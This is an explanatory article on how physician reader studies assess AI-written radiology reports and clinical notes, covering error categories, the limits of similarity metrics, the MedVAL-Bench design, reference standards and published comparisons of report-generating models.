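# Physician reader studies for evaluating AI-written clinical reports

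## What a physician reader study is and why AI-written reports need one

A physician reader study is an experiment in which several doctors, called readers, read a fixed set of clinical texts under set conditions and grade each one, for example for errors, quality or danger to the patient. The texts here are radiology reports, hospital summaries and visit notes drafted by AI systems, mostly language models. Researchers use the grades to decide whether a system writes well enough for use in a clinic and to find out whether a cheaper automatic measure of quality is reliable.

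### The texts and their errors

Radiology reports are the most studied kind. After looking at an X-ray or scan, a radiologist writes a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which briefly states the conclusion. For a chest X-ray, the impression can be a single sentence, as *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* notes. An AI system may write the whole report from the image, or only the impression from a radiologist's findings. In the second case, the findings are the source text that a reader can check the output against.

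Internal medicine physicians judge other kinds of text, including hospital courses and visit notes. A hospital course tells what happened to a patient between admission and discharge. It is part of the discharge summary, which goes to the doctors who take over the patient's care. A visit note records an outpatient appointment and usually closes with an "assessment and plan", which states what the doctor thinks is wrong and what happens next. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, assembled several of these kinds of text in one dataset, MedVAL-Bench. The source texts differ greatly in length. The findings sections average 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the hospital courses 543, and the conversations behind the visit notes about 1,500. A reader can hold a whole findings section in mind while checking an impression, but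 not a whole transcript while checking a visit note.

Aali and colleagues sort most errors into omissions, hallucinations and misjudged certainty. An invented example has one of each. Suppose a radiologist writes these findings:

> Moderate right pleural effusion, larger than before. Hazy opacity at the right base, possibly early pneumonia. New 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe. Heart size normal.

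And suppose an AI system condenses them into this impression:

> Enlarging right pleural effusion. Right lower lobe pneumonia. Enlarged heart.

The first sentence is correct, because the fluid around the right lung has increased. The AI left out the nodule, a serious omission because a new nodule of that size normally calls for further tests. The enlarged heart is a hallucination, since the radiologist called the heart size normal. Some researchers, including Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, prefer the term "commission error" for an unsupported statement. The pneumonia is based on the findings, but the AI removed "possibly early". That is overstated certainty, and it could lead to a patient being given unnecessary antibiotics.

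In a real case that Aali and colleagues print, the radiologist had found calcified granulomas (usually the scars of an old infection) and calcium deposits over the aortic arch, but no opacity to suggest pneumonia. The model's impression included the words "Suggestive of pneumonia" and placed the calcium in the pulmonary artery. The physician listed those two errors and gave the impression the worst of four risk grades. The impression also left out the granulomas, but the physician did not mark this as an error. The study's instructions were to mark an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety, and old granulomas seldom do. A reader therefore needs clinical judgment to tell an omission from a sensible abridgement, and cannot find omissions just by listing what the shorter text lacks.

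### From imaging trials to free text

Reader studies predate AI-written reports and come from trials of imaging devices, which test whether doctors diagnose better with a new scanner or new software. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of test. A standalone test measures the device's performance by itself and is largely computational. When a clinician has to interpret the device's output, the US Food and Drug Administration generally also requires a reader study, which assesses the device in the hands of its users.

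The usual physician reader study is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers read many cases. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical one has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. Each radiologist rates how confident they are that the disease is present in each case. Statisticians often summarize the ratings as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists the accepted precautions: the same radiologists read the same patients with both tests, in random order, without knowing who is ill or how common the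 disease is in the sample, and often with at least a month between two readings of the same case.

Much of this design carries over to studies of free text, including the shared set of cases and the random order, but the doctors' role changes. In a device trial, the investigators establish who has the disease and then score the radiologists against that. When the study is of AI-written reports, the physicians score the text instead. Their scores are the study's result, and often there is no independent answer to check them against.

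A report is also harder to score than a single diagnosis. A diagnosis of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) is right or wrong, but a report can correctly identify the pneumothorax while placing it on the wrong side, omitting a nodule and describing a shadow with too much certainty. These errors vary in seriousness, and many differently worded reports would be equally correct. Someone has to decide what counts as an error, how much weight each error gets and what the reader should compare the report with. A trial with a single confidence scale leaves far fewer of these decisions open.

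### Why automatic similarity scores do not suffice

Doctors' time is expensive, so developers have long used software to score AI-written reports by how closely they resemble a report a human wrote for the same patient. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so "collapsed lung" can match "pneumothorax". RadGraph F1 extracts the clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports and measures how much the two sets overlap.

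The weakness of word overlap shows up in a two-sentence example. Take this as the human reference, 20 words long:

> The heart is normal in size and all visible ribs are intact. There is no pneumothorax on the left side.

Now replace "no" with "a". The patient has acquired a collapsed lung. ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. It divides the length of that series by the length of the candidate (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Here 19 of 20 words match, so precision, recall and the final score are all 0.95. Compare a correct report in a different style:

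> Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No fracture. No left pneumothorax.

Only "normal", "no" and "pneumothorax" match in order. Precision is 3/10 and recall is 3/20, so the score is 0.20. The dangerous report scores much higher than the correct one.

The problem also occurs in longer texts. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword AI-written chest CT reports without changing their clinical content, and the text-similarity scores fell by 1 to 49 percent. When the model instead added several factual errors to correct reports, BERTScore fell by about 2 percent. Nobody independently checked the model's edits, so the exact figures are uncertain. One changed word can matter just as much in a visit note. In an example from Aali and colleagues, the doctor had described a wrist fracture as extra-articular (outside the joint), but the AI-written note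 called it intra-articular. The note also had the wrong brace instructions, and the physician gave it the worst risk grade.

The best-known early test of the scores against doctors came from a Harvard Medical School group, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. For each of 50 chest X-ray studies, they used four automatic metrics to search an archive of existing reports, and took the report that scored highest against the original on each metric. Six radiologists, who did not know where these four candidates came from, compared them with the original report and counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories, such as a false finding, an omission or a wrong location. According to Harvard Medical School's news item *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the metrics scored some clinical errors incorrectly and missed others.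 No model wrote the candidates, although the news item misleadingly calls them AI-generated. The dataset also concentrates on fairly good reports, as its documentation warns.

This detail matters because the scores look much better on those archived reports than on most later sets. *RadEval* (2025) introduced a set of 624 model-written chest X-ray reports, and *CRIMSON* (2026) added a set of 200. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) added 300 CT reports, most of which contain errors planted by a language model, and collected the results for all four sets. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a metric and the radiologists rank all reports in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

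| Reports | Errors counted | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 archived chest X-ray reports (Yu and colleagues) | all | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 200 model-written chest X-ray reports (*CRIMSON*) | significant | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 624 model-written chest X-ray reports (*RadEval*) | significant | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 300 CT reports, most with planted errors (Corbière and colleagues) | significant | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

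The rows are not strictly comparable, since the first counts all errors and the others only significant ones. The 624 reports also mix findings sections with impressions, and when *RadEval* compared only reports on the same patient, BERTScore and BLEU did show some relation to significant errors. Similarity scores therefore range from moderately useful to useless depending on which reports are tested, and a developer with a new system can't know in advance which case applies. The drop may occur because modern models write fluent, conventional radiology prose whether or not the content is right. Corbière and colleagues similarly argue that fluency no longer signals correctness.

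Aali and colleagues compared the metrics with physicians' risk grades instead of error counts. Across 190 AI-written impressions, the correlation with risk was 0.26 for ROUGE-L, 0.16 for RadGraph and 0.14 for BERTScore. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even ROUGE-L accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in risk. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the metrics because they measured resemblance to a human-written impression, whereas the physicians checked each output against the findings. An impression can be faithful to the findings without resembling the human's version. Aali and colleagues had also asked the model to introduce errors into most of the outputs. But the near-zero figures for the 624 reports above come from ordinary model output, so planted errors cannot fully explain the weak correlations.

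Newer metrics use a language model to look for clinical errors, and they agree with radiologists more closely than earlier metrics do. Physician readers are still needed, because the only evidence that these metrics work is their agreement with physicians' labels. *CRIMSON* includes a test of 30 cases built on radiologists' judgment, in which every earlier metric got fewer than 35 percent right and the new one got all 30. The same team wrote the test and the metric, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The obvious next step would be to check the metric against an independent set of physician grades.

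Physicians' opinions can also be poor evidence. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of AI report generation and judged none to be at low risk of bias, rating 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. The faults they looked for included incomplete blinding and a weak or unclear reference standard, which is whatever the text is checked against.

### Three senses of "gold standard"

Papers in this field routinely call physicians' grades the gold standard. The phrase can mean the truth about the patient, the best judgment available, or the label used to score other measures, and these can differ even for a single nodule.

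Suppose an AI-written report of a chest X-ray mentions a small nodule that isn't in the radiologist's original report. Most automatic metrics use the original report as the label, so they would count the nodule as a hallucination and lower the AI system's score. Corbière and colleagues concede that a claim marked "unsupported" in their own scoring may be a true finding that the radiologist left out. If three experienced radiologists looked at the X-ray again and all saw the nodule, their judgment, the best available, would overturn the label. But a CT scan the next day might show that the panel was wrong too, and that the shadow was only a blood vessel seen end-on. The CT comes closest to the truth about the patient, and most studies of AI-written text have nothing like it.

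Device trials also blur the line between expert judgment and truth. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes a common arrangement in which independent experts, separate from the readers, supply what the trial calls the "gold standard" or "ground truth". This does little harm as long as everyone remembers what information the experts had. The physicians who graded the 190 impressions for Aali and colleagues had the findings but not the image. If a radiologist had missed a tumor, an impression that also omitted it could have earned the safest grade.

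The choice of label also determines what a study can test. If a human report serves as the label, it has no errors by definition, so no AI system can do better. *RadRef* (2026) instead had two radiologists mark false findings and omissions in 200 reports on 100 chest X-ray studies, half of them written by radiologists and half by AI systems, which made it possible for the human reports to score worse. But the two radiologists often disagreed about omissions, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.39.

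## A complete example with twelve physicians and 840 texts

MedVAL-Bench, the Stanford dataset behind several of the examples above, pairs each of 840 AI-written texts with a physician's list of errors and a risk grade from 1 (safe) to 4 (dangerous). Aali and colleagues built it to test model judges, which are language models that grade text in place of a physician. For most of the texts, they therefore told the model writing them to include errors, which would make no sense in a study of how well AI systems write.

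### Six tasks and twelve readers

In each of six tasks, a language model received a source text and turned it into something else.

| Source text | What the model wrote | Texts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a medication | Answer | 135 | 2 internal medicine physicians |
| Patient's health query | One question of at most 15 words | 120 | 3 internal medicine physicians |
| Chest X-ray findings | Impression | 190 | 5 radiology readers |
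| Radiology impression | Plain-language version for the patient | 190 | 5 radiology readers |
| Hospital course | Spanish translation | 120 | 3 bilingual internal medicine residents |
| Conversation between doctor and patient | Assessment and plan | 85 | 2 internal medicine physicians |

Five readers graded the texts for both radiology tasks: four board-certified radiologists, who had completed their training and passed the specialty's examinations, and one resident still in training. Four board-certified internal medicine physicians graded the medication answers, shortened queries and visit notes, and three bilingual residents graded the translations. If each group split its work evenly, each radiology reader graded 76 texts, each internist 85 and each bilingual resident 40, plus any texts that several people read.

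The source texts came from public collections. The chest X-ray findings are from a patient database in Indiana. The impressions for simplification are from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cover several examination types, including head CT, brain MRI and mammography. Clinicians at the same hospital wrote the hospital courses, and the model only translated them, so MedVAL-Bench contains no AI-written hospital courses. The closest match for a developer of discharge-summary software is the set of 85 visit notes, where the model had to condense a long conversation.

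### Errors made to order

A good model makes few serious errors in ordinary use, which makes it hard to test a judge on the model's ordinary outputs. If 95 of 100 texts are safe, a judge that labels every text safe is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five unsafe texts. Aali and colleagues therefore wanted texts at every level of danger. For each source text, they added one of four instructions to the model's prompt, chosen at random with equal probability, so each instruction should have gone to about 210 texts.

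The instructions correspond to the four risk levels that the physicians later used:

| Level | What the model had to produce | What the reader's grade meant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | No clinically meaningful inconsistencies | Use without further review |
| 2, low risk | Subtle inconsistencies, unlikely to influence decisions | Safe, review optional |
| 3, moderate risk | Inconsistencies that could plausibly affect interpretation or decisions | Review, and possibly revise, before use |
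| 4, high risk | One or more errors that could lead to wrong or unsafe decisions | Discard, regenerate or escalate to an expert |

For a simpler yes-or-no test, the team counted levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe.

Aali and colleagues report that the model often deviated from its instructions, so the texts contain both planted and spontaneous errors. This is a good reason to use the physician's grade as the label and ignore the level requested in the prompt.

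*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a more tightly controlled experiment. A model inserted a single error of a chosen type, such as a wrong dose, into an existing answer to a health question. Software checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and another model confirmed that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, assessed 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. They judged the error clinically significant in 80.3 percent of reviews, but in about a fifth they did not, even though the errors had passed both checks. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs.

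Pairs of texts that differ by one error also make any difference between their grades easy to interpret. MedVAL-Bench has only one output for each source text, and that output may contain several errors of different origins. Outside researchers can't easily separate these errors by origin. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) released the texts, error lists and grades in one file, but their description of its columns includes none for the instruction that the model received.

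The level 1 texts also don't represent ordinary AI output. Aali and colleagues call them "unconstrained", but they prompted the model to avoid clinically meaningful inconsistencies. A hospital's drafting software might not include that instruction.

### The readers' form

Each reader saw the source text, labeled as expert-written, and then the output, labeled as AI-generated. The form did not mention planted errors.

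It is less certain that all twelve readers were unaware of the distortions. Physicians helped to define the risk levels and design the distortions, and the readers are co-authors. The paper's list of contributions names one person as both a reader and an adviser on study design, but it may contain a mistake, since it names thirteen readers instead of twelve. This matters because a physician who expects planted errors may search harder and grade more severely than one who takes the text for ordinary output.

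The first part of the form was for errors. The reader numbered them and quoted the exact words concerned, or wrote "None". Slips without clinical consequences, such as the missing granulomas in the earlier chest X-ray example, did not count. There were eleven categories:

| Group | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Fabricated claim | A claim that is absent from the source |
| | Misleading justification | Wrong reasoning that leads to a misleading conclusion |
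| | Detail misidentification | A detail from the source, given incorrectly |
| | False comparison | A comparison that the source does not support |
| | Incorrect recommendation | A diagnosis or follow-up that goes beyond the source |
| Omissions | Missing claim | A claim left out |
| | Missing comparison | A change over time left out |
| | Missing context | Details left out that the reader needs to interpret a claim |
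| Misjudged certainty | Overstating intensity | Too much urgency, severity or confidence |
| | Understating intensity | Too little of any of these |
| Other | Other | Anything else |

One instruction said readers could "reassign, revise, add, or remove errors", which is odd wording for a blank form. Perhaps it only meant that they could revise their own lists. But if some lists already contained suggested errors, the readers may have relied on them. Aali and colleagues, however, describe showing the physicians only the source text and the output.

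In the second part, the reader chose a risk level. The form defined the levels only by what should happen to the text next, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The descriptions of likely harm were in the models' prompts but not on the physicians' form. Two physicians could therefore agree on how dangerous an error was and still choose different risk levels, because one was more willing to let AI-written text through without review.

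### One text through the form

A published example from the plain-language task begins with the impression from a chest CT. The radiologist had written that hazy areas in the lungs had resolved and that extensive air trapping (air that stays in the lungs after breathing out) had improved slightly. Overall, the findings suggested airways disease, "probably asthma", with no evidence of a particular interstitial lung disease.

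The model's version for the patient said that some of the cloudy areas had cleared and that some trapped air remained, though a little less than before. It also said that the patient might have asthma or another breathing condition, and that there was no sign of a more serious lung disease. It ended with "we may need to monitor for signs of respiratory infections".

A strict reader could find several faults here. The model reduced "extensive" air trapping to "some", which might count as understating intensity. It weakened "probably asthma" to "might have asthma or another breathing condition". The radiologist said that the hazy areas had resolved, but the patient was told only that some of them had. The physician listed none of these as errors, presumably because they would not change what anyone did next. The physician listed only the sentence about monitoring for infections, which had no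 basis in the impression, and graded the text level 3, so someone would have to review it before the patient saw it.

The advice about infections was an error because the model was supposed to restate the impression, which contained no such advice. The advice itself is mild, and a doctor might well give it to a patient with diseased airways. The example also shows that the categories overlap, since a follow-up that goes beyond the source fits both "incorrect recommendation" and "fabricated claim".

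A single error can lead to level 2, 3 or 4, depending on what it is. In one message, a patient with a bone marrow disease asked for help with low copper levels and mentioned treatment with the chemotherapy drug Vidaza. The model shortened the message to a question about copper and "current treatments". The physician marked the missing drug as lost context and gave the text level 2. Aali and colleagues illustrate level 4 with an AI-written impression that reports a small pleural effusion, although the findings rule one out.

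### The errors that readers found

Aali and colleagues found that the average number of errors per text does rise with the grade, from 0.14 at level 1 to 3.24 at level 4. This is only weak evidence that the grades are valid. The same physician listed the errors and then chose the level on the same form, and would be unlikely to call a text safe after listing four clinically relevant errors.

The figure for level 1 means that readers listed about one error for every seven texts that could supposedly go out without review. The form's rule was to list only clinically relevant errors, so some readers must have either listed small slips that the rule excluded or decided that an error could be relevant and still harmless.

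Fabricated claims made up 45.7 percent of all errors, but this figure can't be generalized to the ordinary output of medical language models, where the proportions could be quite different. Most of the prompts asked for "inconsistencies", and adding a false statement is probably the easiest way for a model to comply. The category is also broad enough to include errors that another reader would classify differently, as the CT example shows. Omissions may be undercounted too, because a missing sentence is harder to notice than an added one.

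### Limits of the design

All the grades concern consistency with a source text. A reader without the image cannot catch a missed tumor, and readers in the other tasks faced a similar limit because they had no access to the patient or the full record. The form also had no question about readability, so a plain-language version of an impression could be accurate and earn the safest grade but still confuse the patient.

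The medication questions fit this design badly. They average ten tokens, which gives the reader almost nothing to check an answer against. One person asked when skin redness starts with fluorouracil, a drug that attacks abnormal skin cells. The model answered that it typically starts within two to four days. The physician marked this as unsupported by the reference and gave it level 3. Almost any answer would fail that standard if it were applied literally. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that the source is often insufficient here and say they wanted to see whether model judges could draw on their own medical knowledge. The physicians presumably had to draw on theirs too, at least some of the time. The grades for these 135 texts, which make up 16 percent of the dataset, don't mean quite the same thing as the other grades.

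The team chose the mix of errors, so the share of unsafe texts doesn't show how often an AI system writes something unsafe in practice. The mix also affects how useful a model judge appears. For example, a judge might catch 80 percent of unsafe texts and wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones. If half of 1,000 texts are unsafe, it flags 400 unsafe texts and 100 safe ones, so 80 percent of its warnings are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it flags 40 unsafe texts and 190 safe ones, so only 17 percent of its warnings are correct. MedVAL-Bench is much closer to the first situation, while a clinic with a good drafting system would be closer to the second. Comparing two judges on the dataset is still fair in one respect, because both assess the same texts, but neither score predicts how many false alarms a hospital would get.

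Twelve physicians took part, but only two graded the visit notes. Several physicians graded the same 15 texts from each task, 90 in all, and one physician graded each of the other 750. Agreement on the shared texts was high overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.848, where 1 is perfect), though Aali and colleagues warn that the sample is sparse. They could not include more shared texts because physicians' time was limited.

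The authors, including the readers, also give Stanford University as their only affiliation. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, argue that small panels, often from one institution or specialty, leave it unclear whether other physicians would reach the same results. MedVAL-Bench spans two specialties, but the objection applies within each task. Radiologists at another hospital might be more or less tolerant of the unrequested advice in the CT example, and the dataset can't show whether they would be. Co-authorship is a further weakness because it gave the readers a stake in the paper's success, but they probably couldn't have acted on that stake without knowing how the model judges had graded the same text.

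## Choosing the comparison, the reference standard and the cases

The physicians who graded MedVAL-Bench saw one AI-written text at a time, with no physician's version to compare it with, which suited a test of models as judges. A hospital considering drafting software has three other questions, each of which needs a different study design: whether the software's reports are as good as those of its own radiologists, what kinds of mistakes they contain, and whether a radiologist who starts from an AI draft finishes with a better report.

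| Design | What the readers do | What the result shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single report | Grade one report on its own | How often a report is usable | Small differences between two authors |
| Preference | Choose the better of two reports | Which report doctors would rather have | Whether either report is safe |
| Error correction | Mark and rewrite what is wrong | The number and kinds of errors | Often, what the report left out |
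| Assisted reading | Write reports with and without an AI draft | The time and quality of the final report | How good the AI system is alone |

### Grading one report at a time

Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, tested an AI system that writes reports on coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries taken after dye is injected. Two cardiologists viewed 288 angiograms, each with a single report beside it. Either the AI system or the operator, the cardiologist who originally reported the examination, had written the report, and the format was the same for both. The cardiologists judged the AI reports usable in 76 percent of evaluations and the operators' reports usable in 88 percent.

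This design resembles ordinary care, where a doctor receives one report and must decide whether to rely on it. But the AI reports and the operators' reports largely concern different patients, so a few harder cases in one group can shift the result. The two readers also agreed poorly on which reports were unacceptable, and Harrabi and colleagues warn that the percentages depend on who reads the reports.

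The 76 percent figure also applies to only one setting of the system. Nearly all the unacceptable AI reports had missed a severe narrowing near the start of a major artery. The software mentioned a narrowing only when the model's estimated probability reached 50 percent. At this threshold, it caught 51 percent of severe narrowings in the left main artery, and 68 percent of its warnings there were correct. A much lower threshold would have caught 87 percent, but only 32 percent of the warnings would have been correct. Readers might have graded the same model's reports quite differently at that threshold.

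### Choosing between two reports

In a preference test, the reader sees two reports on the same image, which removes differences between patients from the comparison. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test of this kind on Flamingo-CXR, a Google system for chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists in India judged reports on X-rays from American intensive care and from Indian hospitals, with two radiologists per case. They could prefer the AI report or the original, or call the two equivalent.

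Individual radiologists found the AI report equivalent or better in 43 percent of the American cases and 60 percent of the Indian ones. The abstract reports a more favorable result, that at least one of the two radiologists "preferred" the AI report in over 60 percent of cases in both datasets. That figure includes cases in which the radiologist called the reports equivalent, and requiring only one of the two radiologists to favor the AI report or call it equivalent raises the percentage. If two readers judge independently and each has a 43 percent chance of finding the AI report at least equal, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.57², or 68 percent. The chance that both do is 0.43², or 18 percent. The same judgments can therefore be reported as 18, 43 or 68 percent, depending on the counting rule.

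*ChestX-Transcribe* reports that the later journal version gives 56.1 percent for intensive care and 77.7 percent for the other patients. According to Huang and colleagues, these are the percentages of cases in which at least half of the raters found the AI report equivalent or better, so the lenient rule still applied.

Some researchers make readers choose between two reports without the option of a tie. But two reports on a normal X-ray may differ only in style, and then the choice measures taste. Allowing ties, and publishing wins, losses and ties separately, is safer. Even a clear win is weak evidence of safety, since a reader can prefer the better of two reports that both miss a collapsed lung.

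### Correcting errors in reports of either origin

Tanno and colleagues also gave the radiologists single reports to correct, some written by the AI system and some by the original radiologist, without revealing which. To correct an error, a radiologist selected the passage, chose a reason (wrong finding, wrong location or wrong severity), stated whether the error was clinically significant and typed a replacement.

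On abnormal American X-rays, readers found an average of 0.29 significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original report. On abnormal Indian X-rays, the figures were 0.09 and 0.11. The AI system therefore made about three times as many significant errors as the radiologists on the American X-rays and roughly as many on the Indian ones. A preference test would also have shown a gap, but it would not have shown that wrong locations were a particular problem in the American reports.

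The form also made omissions hard to record. Readers had to select a faulty passage, but if a report never mentions a nodule, there is no passage to select. They could add the nodule when replacing some other sentence, but none of the three reasons described an omission, so the counts may well be too low.

The researchers also inserted the corrections into the AI reports and had other radiologists compare the results with the patients' original reports. At least one of two readers found the corrected report equivalent or better in 66 percent of the American cases and 80 percent of the Indian ones, up from 54 and 63 percent before correction. This was a simulation of teamwork, in which nobody measured how long the corrections took or wrote a report for a waiting patient.

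### Writing with an AI draft

Assisted reading directly tests how well physicians work with the AI. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues (2025) had five radiologists interpret 758 chest X-rays, first unaided and then with drafts from AIRead, a commercial system. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. On a subset of 258 X-rays, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they reported) for pleural lesions rose from 77.7 to 87.4 percent.

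All five radiologists worked without the drafts first, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from remembering the images. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a smaller study with a better design, in which three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice and the assisted reading was equally likely to come first or second. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* points out that the corresponding author on Hong's study also worked for the model's developer.

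A draft can also change what readers believe they see. In one of Hong's cases, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule when they read without the AI draft. The draft mentioned "granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars. With the draft, four of the five used that term, and only one still mentioned a nodule. The draft may have been right, but a wrong draft could produce the same consensus, so better agreement between assisted readers is poor evidence of accuracy.

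Radiologists' acceptance of AI drafts can also change over time. In a separate experiment by Hong's group with 756 X-rays, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6 to 60.2 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers cautioned that this growing comfort did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

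Reading time is just as ambiguous. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* gives a median of 12 seconds for a normal chest X-ray with AI assistance, down from two minutes. Either the drafts needed almost no work or the radiologists had stopped checking them closely, and it is impossible to tell which from reading time alone. Drafts also don't always save time. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which editing AI-written impressions took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline.

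### Assisted reading in live practice

A Northwestern University group found that radiologists who used AI drafts in clinical work documented more efficiently without a loss of quality, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025). Because this was a cohort study, other differences between assisted and unassisted work could have affected the result. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues instead randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from their system, Janus-Pro-CXR. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before release.

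Five experts scored the assisted reports at 4.36 out of 5 on average and the unassisted ones at 4.12. Writing took 120.6 seconds with the draft and 147.6 without. When the experts had to choose between the two reports, most of them preferred the assisted one in 54.3 percent of cases. Most preferred the AI system's unedited report to the unassisted one in 30.4 percent of cases. The drafts therefore helped junior doctors even though they were usually worse than what those doctors wrote alone.

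The assisted group diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 percent of patients and the other group in 36.1 percent. Both groups saw the same patients, so a difference in illness cannot explain the gap. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave the junior radiologists the confidence to write "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis". This was an improvement if the disease was present, but otherwise the software led them to overstate their certainty.

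The study can't settle the matter because its reference standard was the issued report, which Bai and colleagues concede is imperfect. The standard is also somewhat circular, since the senior radiologists produced the issued reports by revising the junior radiologists' reports, half of which began as AI drafts. An AI error that the senior radiologist overlooked could therefore end up in the standard.

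### What the readers check the report against

The choice of reference standard decides which errors a study can detect at all.

| Reference standard | Errors that it exposes | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Unsupported statements, omissions | Mistakes in the source |
| Image | Also findings that the first doctor missed | Disease that the readers overlook too |
| Independent test | Also findings that every reader overlooked | Disease that the second test misses |
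| Later outcome | Wrong predictions about the patient's course | Harmless-looking errors that luck or treatment covered up |

The source text is sufficient as the reference standard when the AI system only condenses it, as when it writes an impression from findings. When the system interprets an image, the reader must at least be able to see that image. Internal medicine physicians seldom have this option, because no single image captures a hospital course. Their closest equivalent to an independent test would be a record that the AI system never received, such as the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs.

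Readers who look at the same image as the original author may make the same mistakes. Harrabi and colleagues' readers accepted 88 percent of the operators' reports. In another part of the study, two cardiologists used software to measure the narrowings in 662 angiograms, and a third resolved large differences. Compared with those measurements, the original reports had identified only 47 percent of the significant narrowings. The two figures come from different samples, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a report can leave out and still look acceptable to a colleague who judges by eye.

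An independent test can also be too strict a standard. A chest CT can show small nodules and thin layers of fluid that no one could find on an X-ray. If the report's author had only the X-ray, missing these findings reflects a limit of X-rays rather than an error in the report.

Later outcomes are even less directly related to the report's text. Harrabi and colleagues followed 350 patients for up to a year to test the model's predictions of heart attacks, urgent procedures and blocked arteries, but did not use these events to grade its reports. Treatment is also an unreliable measure of disease. Among 3,092 patients who did not receive a stent or balloon treatment, the model had flagged about half as diseased. Most of those flagged did have a severe narrowing, but their doctors had chosen surgery or drugs. Treating the absence of a stent as the absence of disease would have counted these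 correct warnings as false alarms.

### Six reports on each of 478 emergency patients

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, combined two reference standards. They included adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT on the same day. Five AI models wrote a report from each X-ray. Three thoracic radiologists then viewed each X-ray and graded the five AI reports and the original radiologist's report, in random order and without knowing the source. There were 478 X-rays, so each of the six sources received 1,434 grades.

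The main outcome was a clinically significant miss that the reader considered unacceptable, the worst grade on a standard peer-review scale.

| Author of the report | Unacceptable significant miss | Usable as is or after minor revision | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma (Google DeepMind) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
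| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

Here, "hallucination" means only information that a single frontal X-ray cannot supply, such as a comparison with an earlier image. An invented collapsed lung would count as a diagnostic error instead.

After the grading was over, the radiologists reviewed the CT scans for 15 specific findings, and software extracted the same findings from the reports. The published counts allow a direct comparison of the radiologists with AIRead:

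| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Found by radiologists / AIRead | False alarms by radiologists / AIRead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 / 200 | 33 / 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 / 138 | 7 / 22 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 / 41 | 11 / 46 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 / 65 | 7 / 89 |

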